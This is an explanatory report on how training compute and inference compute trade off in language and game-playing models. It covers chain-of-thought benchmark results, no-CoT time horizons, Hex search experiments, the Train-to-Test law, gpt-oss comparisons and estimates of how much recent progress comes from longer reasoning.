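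Model size limits how much a model can store. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Its predicted loss of 1.974 corresponds to about 2.8 bits of unpredictable detail per token, or some 500 gigabytes over its 1.4 trillion training tokens. Chinchilla therefore couldn't retain all of its training data even if it used every bit perfectly. A model with 7 billion parameters has only 14 gigabytes, and both models need much of their space for language and general skills.

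Kurtulush's experiments give some idea of how differently size and reasoning affect knowledge and calculation. He tested the two Qwen2.5 models and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with and without written reasoning steps. The tests used 800 questions from each of four benchmarks and the 164 problems of HumanEval, a programming test. ARC-Challenge, one of the benchmarks, consists of school science questions. The table gives the Qwen scores in per cent.

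| Benchmark | 7 billion, immediate | 7 billion, with steps | 32 billion, immediate | 32 billion, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 23.1 | 91.1 | 39.9 | 93.8 |
| MATH | 16.8 | 84.3 | 31.9 | 87.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.1 | 78.7 | 82.0 | 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 | 95.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 45.7 | 62.2 | 85.4 |

On the two mathematics tests, the small model scored more than 50 points higher with written reasoning than the large model did without it. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the large model scored higher even when only the small one wrote out its reasoning. Written reasoning added nothing to the small model's score on ARC-Challenge, while moving to the larger model added four points. The Llama model also gained far more in mathematics, with increases of about 59 points on each mathematics test and about 3 on each of the other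 two.

Kurtulush also found that immediate answers became less accurate as the problems within a benchmark needed more sequential steps, while accuracy with a chain of thought stayed about the same. This fits the serial-depth account. He cites a 2025 review by Sprague and colleagues of more than 100 papers, which found that chain of thought gave large benefits mainly in mathematics and symbolic reasoning. On MMLU, 95 per cent of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the response.

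The study is small, and its evidence on knowledge is weaker than its evidence on mathematics, partly because neither MMLU nor ARC-Challenge tests knowledge alone. On MMLU, the gap between the small model reasoning in steps and the large model answering immediately is within the margin of error. The 800 MMLU questions were consecutive, so they may not represent all 57 subjects. Kurtulush also notes that models may have seen ARC-Challenge in training, which would inflate the scores for immediate answers.

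A search tool reduces the number of facts a model has to store in its parameters. If the model can look up the date of a treaty, a small model can copy it as well as a large one. A 7-billion-parameter model can read a 2,000-token page with the compute that a 70-billion-parameter model uses to write 200 tokens. The small model still has to know what to search for, understand the page and judge whether it is right. Even a relevant passage may not be enough to answer the question. ARC-Challenge contains only questions that a simple retrieval program and a program based on word associations both answered wrongly.

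Search therefore reduces the need for a large model most when a question depends on a single fact that someone has written down. It helps less when a question requires background knowledge, because a model that has never learned a field may not identify which fact it is missing.

### Solutions that the model almost never samples

A model can also have all the facts and still be very unlikely to find the right approach. Repeated attempts help only in proportion to the chance that each one succeeds. At 1 per cent per attempt, 100 attempts give

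1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent,

but at 0.01 per cent they give

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 per cent.

In the second case, a 63 per cent chance of success takes 10,000 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a model needs about 1/p attempts to have a good chance of succeeding at least once, so every tenfold fall in p requires ten times the compute. For the Pythia models that never solved a programming contest problem, p was at or near zero.

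A single long chain of thought can need far fewer tries than repeated complete attempts if the model can tell when it is making progress. Suppose a solution needs five ideas, and the model has a 10 per cent chance of finding each. A complete attempt then succeeds once in 100,000 tries on average. But if the model recognises each correct idea before it goes on, it needs about ten tries per idea, or 50 in all. A model that can't tell a promising idea from a poor one has to finish each attempt to find out, and may not know even then.

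This is another reason reasoning works so well in mathematics and programming, where a model can often check an intermediate result by substituting a number or running a test. Further training or a hint in the prompt can also raise the chance of success, but further training adds to the training compute, and the hint has to come from someone who knows what would help.

### How much can models do without writing anything?

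Immediate answers have kept improving since layer counts stopped growing quickly, though the serial-depth argument might suggest otherwise. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, summarises a study in which they and their colleagues tested 14 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, knowledge, the use of software tools and questions relevant to safety. They used prompts and restrictions on the output to prevent the models from reasoning in writing before answering.

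For each model, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the time people need for the same question. The model's time horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes. The horizon has doubled every 373 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. If the trend continued, it would be about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

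They also measured each question's difficulty by the length, in tokens, of the shortest successful chain of thought from eight attempts by o3-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model. They left out questions it never solved. When answering immediately, GPT-5.5 was right half the time on questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens of reasoning. This roughly indicates how much written reasoning a stronger model can skip, though OpenAI has not published either model's size.

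Depth cannot explain growth this fast. At one doubling every 373 days, the horizon would rise nearly eightfold in three years, while OpenAI's models have stayed within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth since 2023. The newer models must be doing more with about the same number of sequential steps. They may store more facts and ready-made results, do more work in parallel, or have learned shortcuts for calculations that older models could do only in writing. The study doesn't separate these causes. It also doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count, because the models differ in training methods and data as well as size. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some benchmarks include factual recall, but think the overall trend mostly reflects reasoning.

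The accuracy of the horizon estimate depends on the accuracy of the human times. The researchers had measured times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7, which was given examples of human times. Using only the questions with measured times gives a doubling time of 349 days, close to the main result, but the confidence interval widens to between 166 and 1,883 days, or from about six months to five years.

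Critics have also objected that the main analysis contains too few long tasks. It includes only benchmarks with short answers, and just one of these, which tests whether the model can detect sabotage by another AI system, takes people more than half an hour. As a result, Claude Opus 4.7 appears to do well on tasks that take under a minute or about an hour, but poorly on five-minute ones. The researchers reply that the trend barely changes when they add longer tasks that involve writing or using tools, or when they leave out any single benchmark. The critics doubt that the added tasks are free of written reasoning, because a model can reason in code comments.

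The reply is fairly convincing for the present figure, because questions that take people a few minutes most influence where the curve crosses 50 per cent, and the study has many of those. It is less convincing for the forecast of 25 minutes by 2030, because the tests provide little evidence in that range.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In the theorems, allowing a transformer more steps never makes it less capable, but writing out steps can lower a trained model's score. On HumanEval, Kurtulush found that written steps raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 23.2 points and the Llama model's by 9.1, but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's by 28.7, or 47 of the 164 problems.

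Some of that loss may come from the scoring. The test program ran only the longest marked block of code in each response, so a correct solution could fail if the model also wrote a longer example or left the code unmarked. The small model also beat the large one by 12 points without steps, which is odd. However, the smallest student models in Boizard and colleagues' study also did worse on some tasks after learning to reason.

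This can happen when errors accumulate. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of introducing a mistake that the model never corrects, a 500-token chain stays correct 61 per cent of the time and a 5,000-token chain less than 1 per cent. Solutions to the hardest equation problems that Feng and colleagues set were about 500 tokens long. Getting 99 per cent of such solutions right requires an error rate of about 0.002 per cent per token. Their models came close to that rate on one narrow kind of problem after training on a million examples. A general model can't be relied on to be that accurate on an unfamiliar problem, so it has to be able to detect and correct its own mistakes.

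Attempts at repair can do damage too, as when the revision model of Snell and colleagues spoiled about 38 per cent of its correct answers. Suppose that another model has the same fault and puts right a fraction r of its wrong answers each time. If both rates stay constant, its accuracy after many revisions approaches

r/(r + 0.38),

whatever it was at the start. With r at 20 per cent, the limit is about 34 per cent. A model that begins at 50 per cent would fall to 41 after one revision and keep falling, while one that begins at 10 per cent would improve and then level off. More reasoning of this kind helps on problems that the model usually gets wrong and harms it on those it usually gets right, unless a verifier can pick out the best version or the model learns when to stop.

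## Can training and inference compute be combined in one law?

The simplest joint measure adds a model's training compute to the compute it uses per answer, but this sum barely changes when the model reasons for longer. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOPs and raises the compute per answer from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs, the sum grows by about one part in a hundred million. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, the review behind Epoch AI's budget rule, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimate that running a model once takes very roughly the square root of its training compute. A language model produces one token per run, so this model would use about 3 × 10¹² FLOPs per token, and its answers would grow from about 300 tokens to about 30,000. An increase that large can greatly change a model's score, since even ordinary written steps did so in Kurtulush's mathematics tests.

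The lifetime total has the opposite fault, because it can change while the model stays the same. If a model took 10²⁵ FLOPs to train and uses 10¹⁵ per answer, ten billion answers double its lifetime compute. It would then have twice the total of an identical model that nobody used, although the two are equally capable. Lifetime compute therefore can't measure capability, though it is the right quantity for a budget.

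A plain sum also treats a FLOP of inference as always interchangeable with a FLOP of training, which is wrong because an untrained network produces random text however long it runs. A usable joint law has to take training compute and inference compute per answer as separate inputs and allow a FLOP of each to have different effects.

### Equal-capability curves

An equal-capability curve joins all the combinations of training compute and compute per answer that give the same score on a task. The table shows three simple forms the curve could take, where T is training compute, I is compute per answer, and a, b and c are constants.

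| Relation | Capability depends on | How to make up for less training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | aT + bI | Add a fixed number of inference FLOPs for each training FLOP lost |
| Partial substitutes | T × I^b | Multiply inference compute by a fixed factor for each tenfold cut in training |
| Complements | The smaller of T and cI | If T is the smaller, no amount of inference compute helps |

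Simply adding training and inference compute treats them as perfect substitutes, with a unit of either counting the same. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the combinations that give equal capability form a sloping straight line if the two are partial substitutes with a fixed exchange rate between orders of magnitude, and an L if they are complements. The slope of the straight line gives the exchange rate, which is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute needed to replace one order of magnitude of training compute.

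One formula from economics covers all three cases:

(aT^ρ + (1 − a)I^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ = 1, the formula is a weighted sum. As ρ approaches zero it becomes a product of powers, and as ρ becomes very negative it approaches the smaller of the two quantities. Villalobos and Atkinson report that a preliminary study concluded this formula might not describe the tradeoff between training and inference compute well enough. They fitted a separate formula to each technique instead.

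Training and inference compute can substitute for each other even if each makes the other more effective. If capability depends on T × I^b, where T is training compute, I is inference compute and b is a positive constant, a given increase in I adds more when T is larger, but a larger I can also make up for a smaller T. So a small model may still be able to catch up with a large one by reasoning longer, even when reasoning helps the large model more, as it often does on hard tasks.

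Real curves usually slope in the middle and turn into an L at the ends. The pretraining law of Hoffmann and colleagues already gives an example, although it concerns compute per token and not the length of an answer. With T = 6ND and I = 2N, it becomes

L = E + A/(I/2)^α + B/(T/3I)^β.

Using the coefficients estimated by Besiroglu and colleagues, a model half the size of Chinchilla needs only about 30 per cent more training compute to reach the same loss. But a model a fifth of Chinchilla's size, with 14 billion parameters, needs about 20 times as much training compute as Chinchilla and some 140 trillion tokens of text. Models with fewer than about 10.7 billion parameters can't reach that loss with any amount of text.

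### The exchange rate in a board game

Jones (2021) measured how training compute trades off against inference compute in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The programs followed the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, in which a neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a tree search uses those evaluations to look ahead. The network runs once for every position, or node, that the search examines, so an experimenter can increase the compute per move by searching more nodes, without retraining the network.

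On a 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times as much compute could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the compute during play. This trade-off ended when the search was down to a single node and could not be reduced further. Each order of magnitude of training compute replaced about 1.18 orders of magnitude of inference compute, which corresponds to b = 0.85 in the table. If the same rate held for the language model in the opening example, using 100 times as much compute on an answer would have the same effect as using about 50 times as much compute in training.

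Search and training can replace each other here because AlphaZero learns from its own searches. The search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and training then teaches the network to choose those moves without searching. A well-trained network has therefore already learned much of what a weaker one has to find by searching. It seldom learns everything. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes, for example, that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go program, was far stronger with search than without it.

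Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the Hex experiments and found that the exchange rate depends on how strong the program already is. They measured strength in Elo points, a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts how often each wins. Their formula was

Elo = E + σ₁(log C) + σ₂(log M),

where C is training compute, M is the number of nodes searched, and σ₁ and σ₂ are S-shaped curves. While both curves are rising steadily, a fixed multiple of one quantity replaces a fixed multiple of the other. Among weak programs, saving one order of magnitude of training compute took a little more than 1.6 of inference compute. Among strong ones, 1.6 orders of magnitude of training compute were worth only 1.1 of inference compute, or about 0.7 for one.

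The exchange rate between training and inference compute changed because a bigger network could not reach perfect play without search. Within about 500 Elo points of perfect play, programs had to search more nodes to improve. At perfect play, one kind of compute could no longer be traded for the other, and a single combination used the least of both.

Hex suits search well because the program has the exact rules, can simulate any sequence of moves and can determine with certainty who has won. Someone asking a language model for medical advice can't rely on any of these.

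### Other techniques, and answers that are cheap to check

Villalobos and Atkinson also estimated how far other techniques allow training and inference compute to be traded for each other. They counted only the range over which saving a further 1% of one kind of compute requires less than 6% more of the other. The table gives the widest range they found for each technique, in orders of magnitude.

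| Technique | Tested on | Training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the ratio of text to parameters | Language models | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Tree search | Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pruning | Image recognition | About 1 | About 1 |
| Repeated sampling, costly checking | Programming contests | 1 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | Programming contests | 3 | 6 |
| Chain of thought | – | Not estimated | Not estimated |

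Pruning repeatedly removes the parameters with the smallest values and retrains the network. If each round removes 20 per cent of the remaining parameters, cutting a network to a tenth of its size takes about 4.5 times the original training compute. Like training on more text, pruning uses more training compute to save inference compute, so it does not help a developer who wants to train less.

The two rows on repeated sampling use results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that wrote programs for contests. When the system could submit only ten of its attempts, accuracy levelled off because its filter did not always keep a correct one. Under that limit, saving one order of magnitude of training compute took 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute. When every attempt could be tested, inference compute could replace training compute over a far wider range. Villalobos and Atkinson conclude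 that, for tasks whose answers are easy to check, it may be possible to save three or four orders of magnitude of training compute by using five or six more at inference. They had seen this only in programming and formal proofs, and expected it to apply to few economically important tasks, with hacking and chip design as possible examples.

They have little confidence in this exception. The estimate extends their fitted curve over twice the range of the data, and even pass@k levelled off on the mathematics problems that Google's Minerva model attempted. The Pythia models' complete failure on contest problems is another reason for doubt, since checking answers can't help a model that almost never produces a correct one, even if the checking takes no compute.

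A developer can combine techniques. In Hex, changing both network size and the amount of search gave a range nearly equal to the sum of the ranges from changing each alone. Villalobos and Atkinson regard this as a special case, because methods that work in the same way interfere with each other. When checking answers takes a lot of resources, they expect combinations to save at most two or three orders of magnitude of training compute. Two orders of magnitude is about the difference in training compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

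The main weakness of these estimates for this report is that they include no figures for chain of thought. In 2023, people either asked a model to reason step by step or did not, so there was no range of reasoning lengths to fit a curve to. The often-quoted rule that one order of magnitude of training compute can be traded for one or two of inference compute therefore comes from search, sampling, pruning and changes in training data. It may also hold for long reasoning, but Villalobos and Atkinson did not test that.

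### The Train-to-Test law

Roberts and colleagues fitted a single equation to model size, training text and the number of attempts. They call it a Train-to-Test law. It extends the pretraining law of Hoffmann and colleagues with one more term:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ.

L is now the average of −log(pass@k) over the problems in a task, rather than the loss on ordinary text. It falls towards zero as the model's chance of solving each problem at least once in k attempts approaches 1. The new term is the penalty for having only k attempts. When k = 1, this term is constant and the equation has the same form as the pretraining law.

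A power law in k may seem odd, because the chance of failing one problem k times, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially. The explanation is that problems differ in difficulty. Suppose that a benchmark's success rates per attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1),

which is 9 per cent after ten attempts and 1 per cent after a hundred. The easy problems drop out at once, and the hardest ones make up more and more of the rest. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports the same explanation for real benchmarks, where a long tail of very difficult questions turns exponential progress on each question into a power law for the whole.

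Roberts and colleagues then looked for the values of N, D and k that give the lowest loss within two separate budgets:

6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf.

A larger model must train on less text and make fewer attempts. At the best size, the gain from slightly more parameters exactly offsets both losses:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ.

Without the last term, this is the condition for the Chinchilla optimum. The extra term makes the penalty for limited size larger at the optimum than under Chinchilla's rule, so the optimal model is smaller and trains on more text.

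In this equation, a larger inference budget raises k and shrinks the extra term, so the best model size moves back towards Chinchilla's. The equation favours a small model because a limited inference budget has to be divided between model size and number of attempts. The shift back may be slow, as Roberts and colleagues found that the recommended overtraining changed little across the inference budgets they tried.

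The researchers fitted the law to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens. The models span 12 levels of training compute, from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Eighty-five of the models came from an existing collection built to study Chinchilla's rule. The researchers trained the other 21 themselves, on far more text per parameter than that rule recommends.

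They also tried a second equation, which predicts pass@k directly. It assumes that success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with shape numbers a and b that depend on the model's loss. The prediction is

pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k)/B(a, b),

where B is a standard mathematical function. With a = b = 1, the success rates are evenly spread and the formula gives the 1/(k + 1) of the example above. In this version, the benefit of extra attempts varies with the quality of the model, which seems more realistic than a term in k that is the same for all models. But the simpler equation predicted better. Fitted only to the 85 older models, it missed the results of the new ones by 2.8 per cent on average, compared with 8.4 per cent for the second equation.

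Roberts and colleagues then compared actual models at the highest training budget, allowing each 2 × 10⁹ FLOPs of inference. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model, with 37 million parameters, scored 49.9 per cent, while the Chinchilla-optimal model, with 455 million, scored 27.3 per cent. The inference budget allowed about 27 attempts with the small model and about two with the larger one. Both used the same training compute, so the small model was trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, and the larger one on about 9 billion.

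The overtrained model also won on the other seven tasks, but some of these wins mean little. On three of the four established benchmarks, neither model reached 1.5 per cent. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the scores were 0.14 and 0.07 per cent. Guessing among the four options would score about 25 per cent, but the researchers measured how likely the models were to produce the text of the right answer unaided. On five of the eight tasks, the model chosen to represent Chinchilla's rule had 901 million parameters. At this training budget, it would have seen only about five tokens per parameter, a quarter of the ratio the rule recommends, and it could make only one attempt.

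The advantage survived further training on the benchmarks' practice questions, though it narrowed in one case. When the training targeted only the answers, the best overtrained model scored 66.8 per cent on SciQ, another science test, and the Chinchilla choice scored 57.6. The best ratio of text to parameters also fell somewhat, because overtrained models are harder to adapt.

These experiments support a joint law for small models and simple tasks, but they don't cover long reasoning. The variable k counts independent attempts, and the law has no term for how much a model writes within each one. Using pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer among the attempts without using any compute. All the models have fewer than a billion parameters, yet the researchers extend their forecasts to 10²⁵ FLOPs of training compute, about 390,000 times the largest amount they tested.

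The equation cannot hold for very large k either. A language model gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts any model would eventually produce every correct answer and L would fall to zero. The equation, however, predicts that L never falls below E + A/N^α + B/D^β. It may describe the range of k in the experiments well, but this floor is not evidence that a small model has a fixed limit.

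*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* derives a joint account of training and inference compute from assumptions about how models work, rather than by fitting scores. It assumes that training gives a model a network of skills, in which harder skills depend on simpler ones, and that inference is a partly random search through that network. From a simplified version, the paper obtains formulas for the success rate and compute of several strategies, including one long chain of thought and many separate attempts. Under these formulas, accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of inference compute, as it often does in experiments, and the best strategy depends on both the task's difficulty and the model's ability. On this account, no single exchange rate between training and inference compute holds for all tasks.

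### What released models show

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for a trade-off between training and inference compute in data on released models, to see whether legal limits on training compute could still restrain models that reason longer. The scores and token counts came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and the training compute figures came from Epoch AI. The four benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very difficult expert questions), and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models by bands of training compute and tokens generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

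Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Among the models released in each half-year, scores also rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. In most half-years, the model that wrote the most did not score highest. The number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time, but the gain per additional token showed no consistent trend.

Each curve connects different models, so a plateau may only show that some weak models write a lot. Tests that vary one model's reasoning effort are better evidence. *MemoReason* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, on questions about real and invented facts. From low to medium effort, accuracy rose by 3.5 points on the real facts and 2.25 on the invented ones. At high effort it fell by about 1.6 points on both, a larger drop than chance would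 explain. But the model scored above 90 per cent on the real facts at medium effort, so it had little room to improve on them.

The post's most specific result is a trade-off between training and inference compute on GPQA-Diamond. To score 70 per cent, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOPs needed 111,300 tokens for the whole test, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. If each run covered the test's 198 questions once, that is about 560 and 8,100 tokens per question. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25) and considers it in line with Villalobos and Atkinson. But 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders of magnitude.

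The same number of tokens can also take different amounts of compute, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and uses fewer FLOPs per token. The data do not include the average model size in each band, but the table shows how much the answer depends on that size, assuming 2N FLOPs per token.

| Size of the model with less training | Extra inference compute | Orders of magnitude |
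|---|---|---|
| Same size as the other | 14 times | 1.16 |
| About a third of the size | 4.5 times | 0.66 |
| A tenth of the size | 1.4 times | 0.16 |

The middle row applies if developers increase model size and training text in equal proportion, because a model trained with a tenth of the compute then has 1/√10 as many parameters. One order of magnitude of training compute can then be traded for only two thirds of an order of magnitude of inference compute. This is below the range of one to two orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson gave, so the claimed agreement depends on assuming that every token takes the same amount of compute.

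The training compute figures add more uncertainty. Each band covers half an order of magnitude, so two models whose bands are a factor of 10 apart could differ in training compute by a factor of about 3 to 32. For most closed models, the training compute is also an estimate. The result is consistent with training and inference compute partly substituting for each other on this one test, but it is too rough to use as a constant in a law.

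### Two models released on the same day

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b together, and they make a cleaner comparison. Both are mixture-of-experts models. The smaller one has 21 billion parameters, 3.6 billion of them active, and the larger one has 117 billion, with 5.1 billion active. The larger model therefore needs only about 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token, though it took about nine times as much compute to train. None of the three assumptions in the table above matches this pair.

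OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores at each effort setting. The table shows the scores at the lowest and highest settings, in per cent. Those for AIME, GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam were obtained without outside tools. SWE-bench Verified is a checked set of real software faults, and HealthBench grades answers in conversations about health.

| Test | 20b, low effort | 20b, high effort | 120b, low effort | 120b, high effort |
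|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 92.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.8 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37.4 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 62.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.2 | 10.9 | 5.2 | 14.9 |
| MMLU | 80.4 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 90.0 |
| HealthBench | 40.4 | 42.5 | 53.0 | 57.6 |

No single exchange rate between training and inference compute could describe both AIME and HealthBench. On AIME, the small model with high effort far outscores the large one with low effort, so longer reasoning more than makes up for a ninefold difference in training compute. On HealthBench, going from low to high effort gains the small model only 2.1 points, leaving it 10.5 points below the large model's lowest setting. Even if each further increase of the same proportion added another 2.1 points, the small model would need five more increases to catch up. The equal-capability curve therefore slopes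 gently for competition mathematics and is close to vertical for health advice.

Ruiloba Portilla used the pair to compare how much each model's score rises as it writes more tokens. On SciCode, which tests programming for scientific research, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of customer service with software tools, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models benefit more from reasoning on harder tests. This is plausible, but each slope is based on only two settings, low and high, so it can't show whether scores level off between them. OpenAI's scores fit the pattern on Humanity's Last Exam but not on SWE-bench Verified, where going from low to high effort raised the smaller model's score by 23.3 points and the larger one's by 14.5.

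The post also states that the larger model scores higher everywhere, which is nearly true of OpenAI's figures. Across 15 tests at three effort settings, counting versions with and without tools separately, the larger model led in 43 of 45 comparisons. The smaller model led by 0.8 points on AIME 2025 with tools at high effort, and by 0.6 points on SWE-bench Verified at medium effort. In another decline within a single model, the smaller model's score on one customer-service test fell from 42.6 at medium effort to 38.0 at high effort.

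Ruiloba Portilla concludes that models with more training compute need fewer tokens to reach a given score. That does not mean they solve a given problem in fewer tokens. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on problems that can be made harder by making them longer, such as adding a list of numbers or deciding whether a string of brackets is properly nested. Each model's success rate fell roughly exponentially with the length n of the problem, in proportion to e^(−n/ν) above a floor. For addition, the scale ν grew with model size N as N^0.69, from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest.

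Among correct answers, however, the larger models wrote about as much as the smaller ones. When the smallest model and the 70-billion-parameter model can both solve a sum, the larger one therefore uses about 47 times as much compute, not counting attention. Its extra parameters let it solve longer problems, which is why it scores higher on a benchmark that mixes short and long problems. An equal-capability curve for a whole benchmark can slope smoothly even if extra tokens cannot make up for the small model's lack of parameters on the hardest problems.

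### Release dates

The models in Ruiloba Portilla's bands also come from different years, and newer models benefit from better methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the effects of scale, advances shared across the field, and techniques particular to one developer. It finds that technical progress has let smaller models reach performance that once required far larger ones. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites estimates that such progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year.

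At those rates, the advantage of ten times more training compute disappears in 1.3 to 3.3 years. A new model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs could match an older one trained with 10²⁵ without using more reasoning tokens. If the models with less training compute are newer on average, the number of extra tokens needed to replace training will look smaller than it is. Newer models also tend to reason longer, so some of the improvement that appears to come from extra tokens may come from better training methods.

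The conversion from tokens to compute also depends on a model's release date. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the size of released models, relative to the Chinchilla optimum, has fallen each year to about 0.58 times its value the year before. At that rate, a model released two years later with the same training compute would have about a third of the parameters and need about a third of the arithmetic per token.

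The post charts release periods separately, and the later curves are higher. But there are too few public test results to separate the effects of training compute, tokens and release date. Measuring the exchange rate between training and inference compute properly would require models trained by the same methods on several compute budgets, each tested at several reasoning lengths. Roberts and colleagues controlled training this way, but they varied the number of attempts instead of reasoning length, and their models were too small to reason at length. The gpt-oss models can reason at length, but two training budgets are too few to show whether the exchange rate stays the same as training compute grows.

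## How much recent progress comes from longer reasoning?

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). Models that don't reason before answering have gained 6 points a year. The gap of 8 points is 57 per cent of the total gain, but it may overstate the contribution of reasoning, because developers put much of their effort into reasoning models and might otherwise have improved the other kind faster.

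The 8 points also combine the effects of two kinds of compute. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason better, and the trained model then writes more tokens for each answer. A developer pays for the training once but for the tokens every time someone uses the model.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, tried to separate the two effects. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes Anthropic built it from. He used scores and token counts from Epoch AI, which had tested the newer model with several limits on its reasoning.

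When Ord plotted the newer model's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens, they lay close to a straight line. The older model's score was slightly below that line. The vertical gap shows how much better the newer model would do with the same number of tokens as the older one. Ord attributes this part of the gain to training and the rest to longer reasoning. The table gives both parts in percentage points.

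| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Further gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the second gain took about 30 times as many tokens, and on GPQA-Diamond more than ten times as many. A straight line can't describe the whole trend, because scores can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent. Ord reports that using S-shaped curves instead changes the numbers, but the gain from training is still well below the gain from tokens.

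In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg had found a roughly even split in the same data. They credited training with all of the improvement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed with extended thinking switched off. But in that mode the model still wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of this gain came from longer answers. Ho and Berg also convert each score into the amount of pretraining compute that would have produced it, whereas Ord counts percentage points.

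Ord's split depends on the order of the steps, because he adds the training first and the tokens second. Suppose the older model had used 30 times as many tokens on MATH and gained x points. The total gain would then divide into

34 = 6 + x + (28 − x),

where 6 points come from training alone, x from tokens alone, and 28 − x only from the two together. Neither analysis measured x. It is probably small if the older model simply writes longer answers, since Ord himself credits reinforcement learning with teaching the newer one to use long chains of thought. It could be larger if the older model makes 30 short attempts and takes a majority vote. The 28 points did require extra tokens, but most of them may have required the training too.

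The comparison covers one pair of models on three tests of mathematics and science, where reasoning tends to help most. Ho and Berg found essentially no gain from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks they could check, including tests of guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction. Ord also had to guess which model Anthropic started from. If that model was better than he assumes, reinforcement learning added even less at equal length.

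### What more reinforcement learning adds

The first reasoning models had received little reinforcement learning compared with their pretraining, so developers could increase the amount of reinforcement learning quickly. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses two charts that OpenAI published with o1 to estimate the benefit. Accuracy on AIME problems rose from about 20 to 80 per cent with about 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33 to 66 per cent with about 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

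The second line is about half as steep, so the same improvement takes twice as many orders of magnitude. Ord concludes that developers need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match 100 times as much inference compute. He rounded that figure, and the four percentages give a factor of about 4,300. A later OpenAI chart, on which accuracy rises from 26 to 88 per cent over four orders of magnitude, gives about 7,400.

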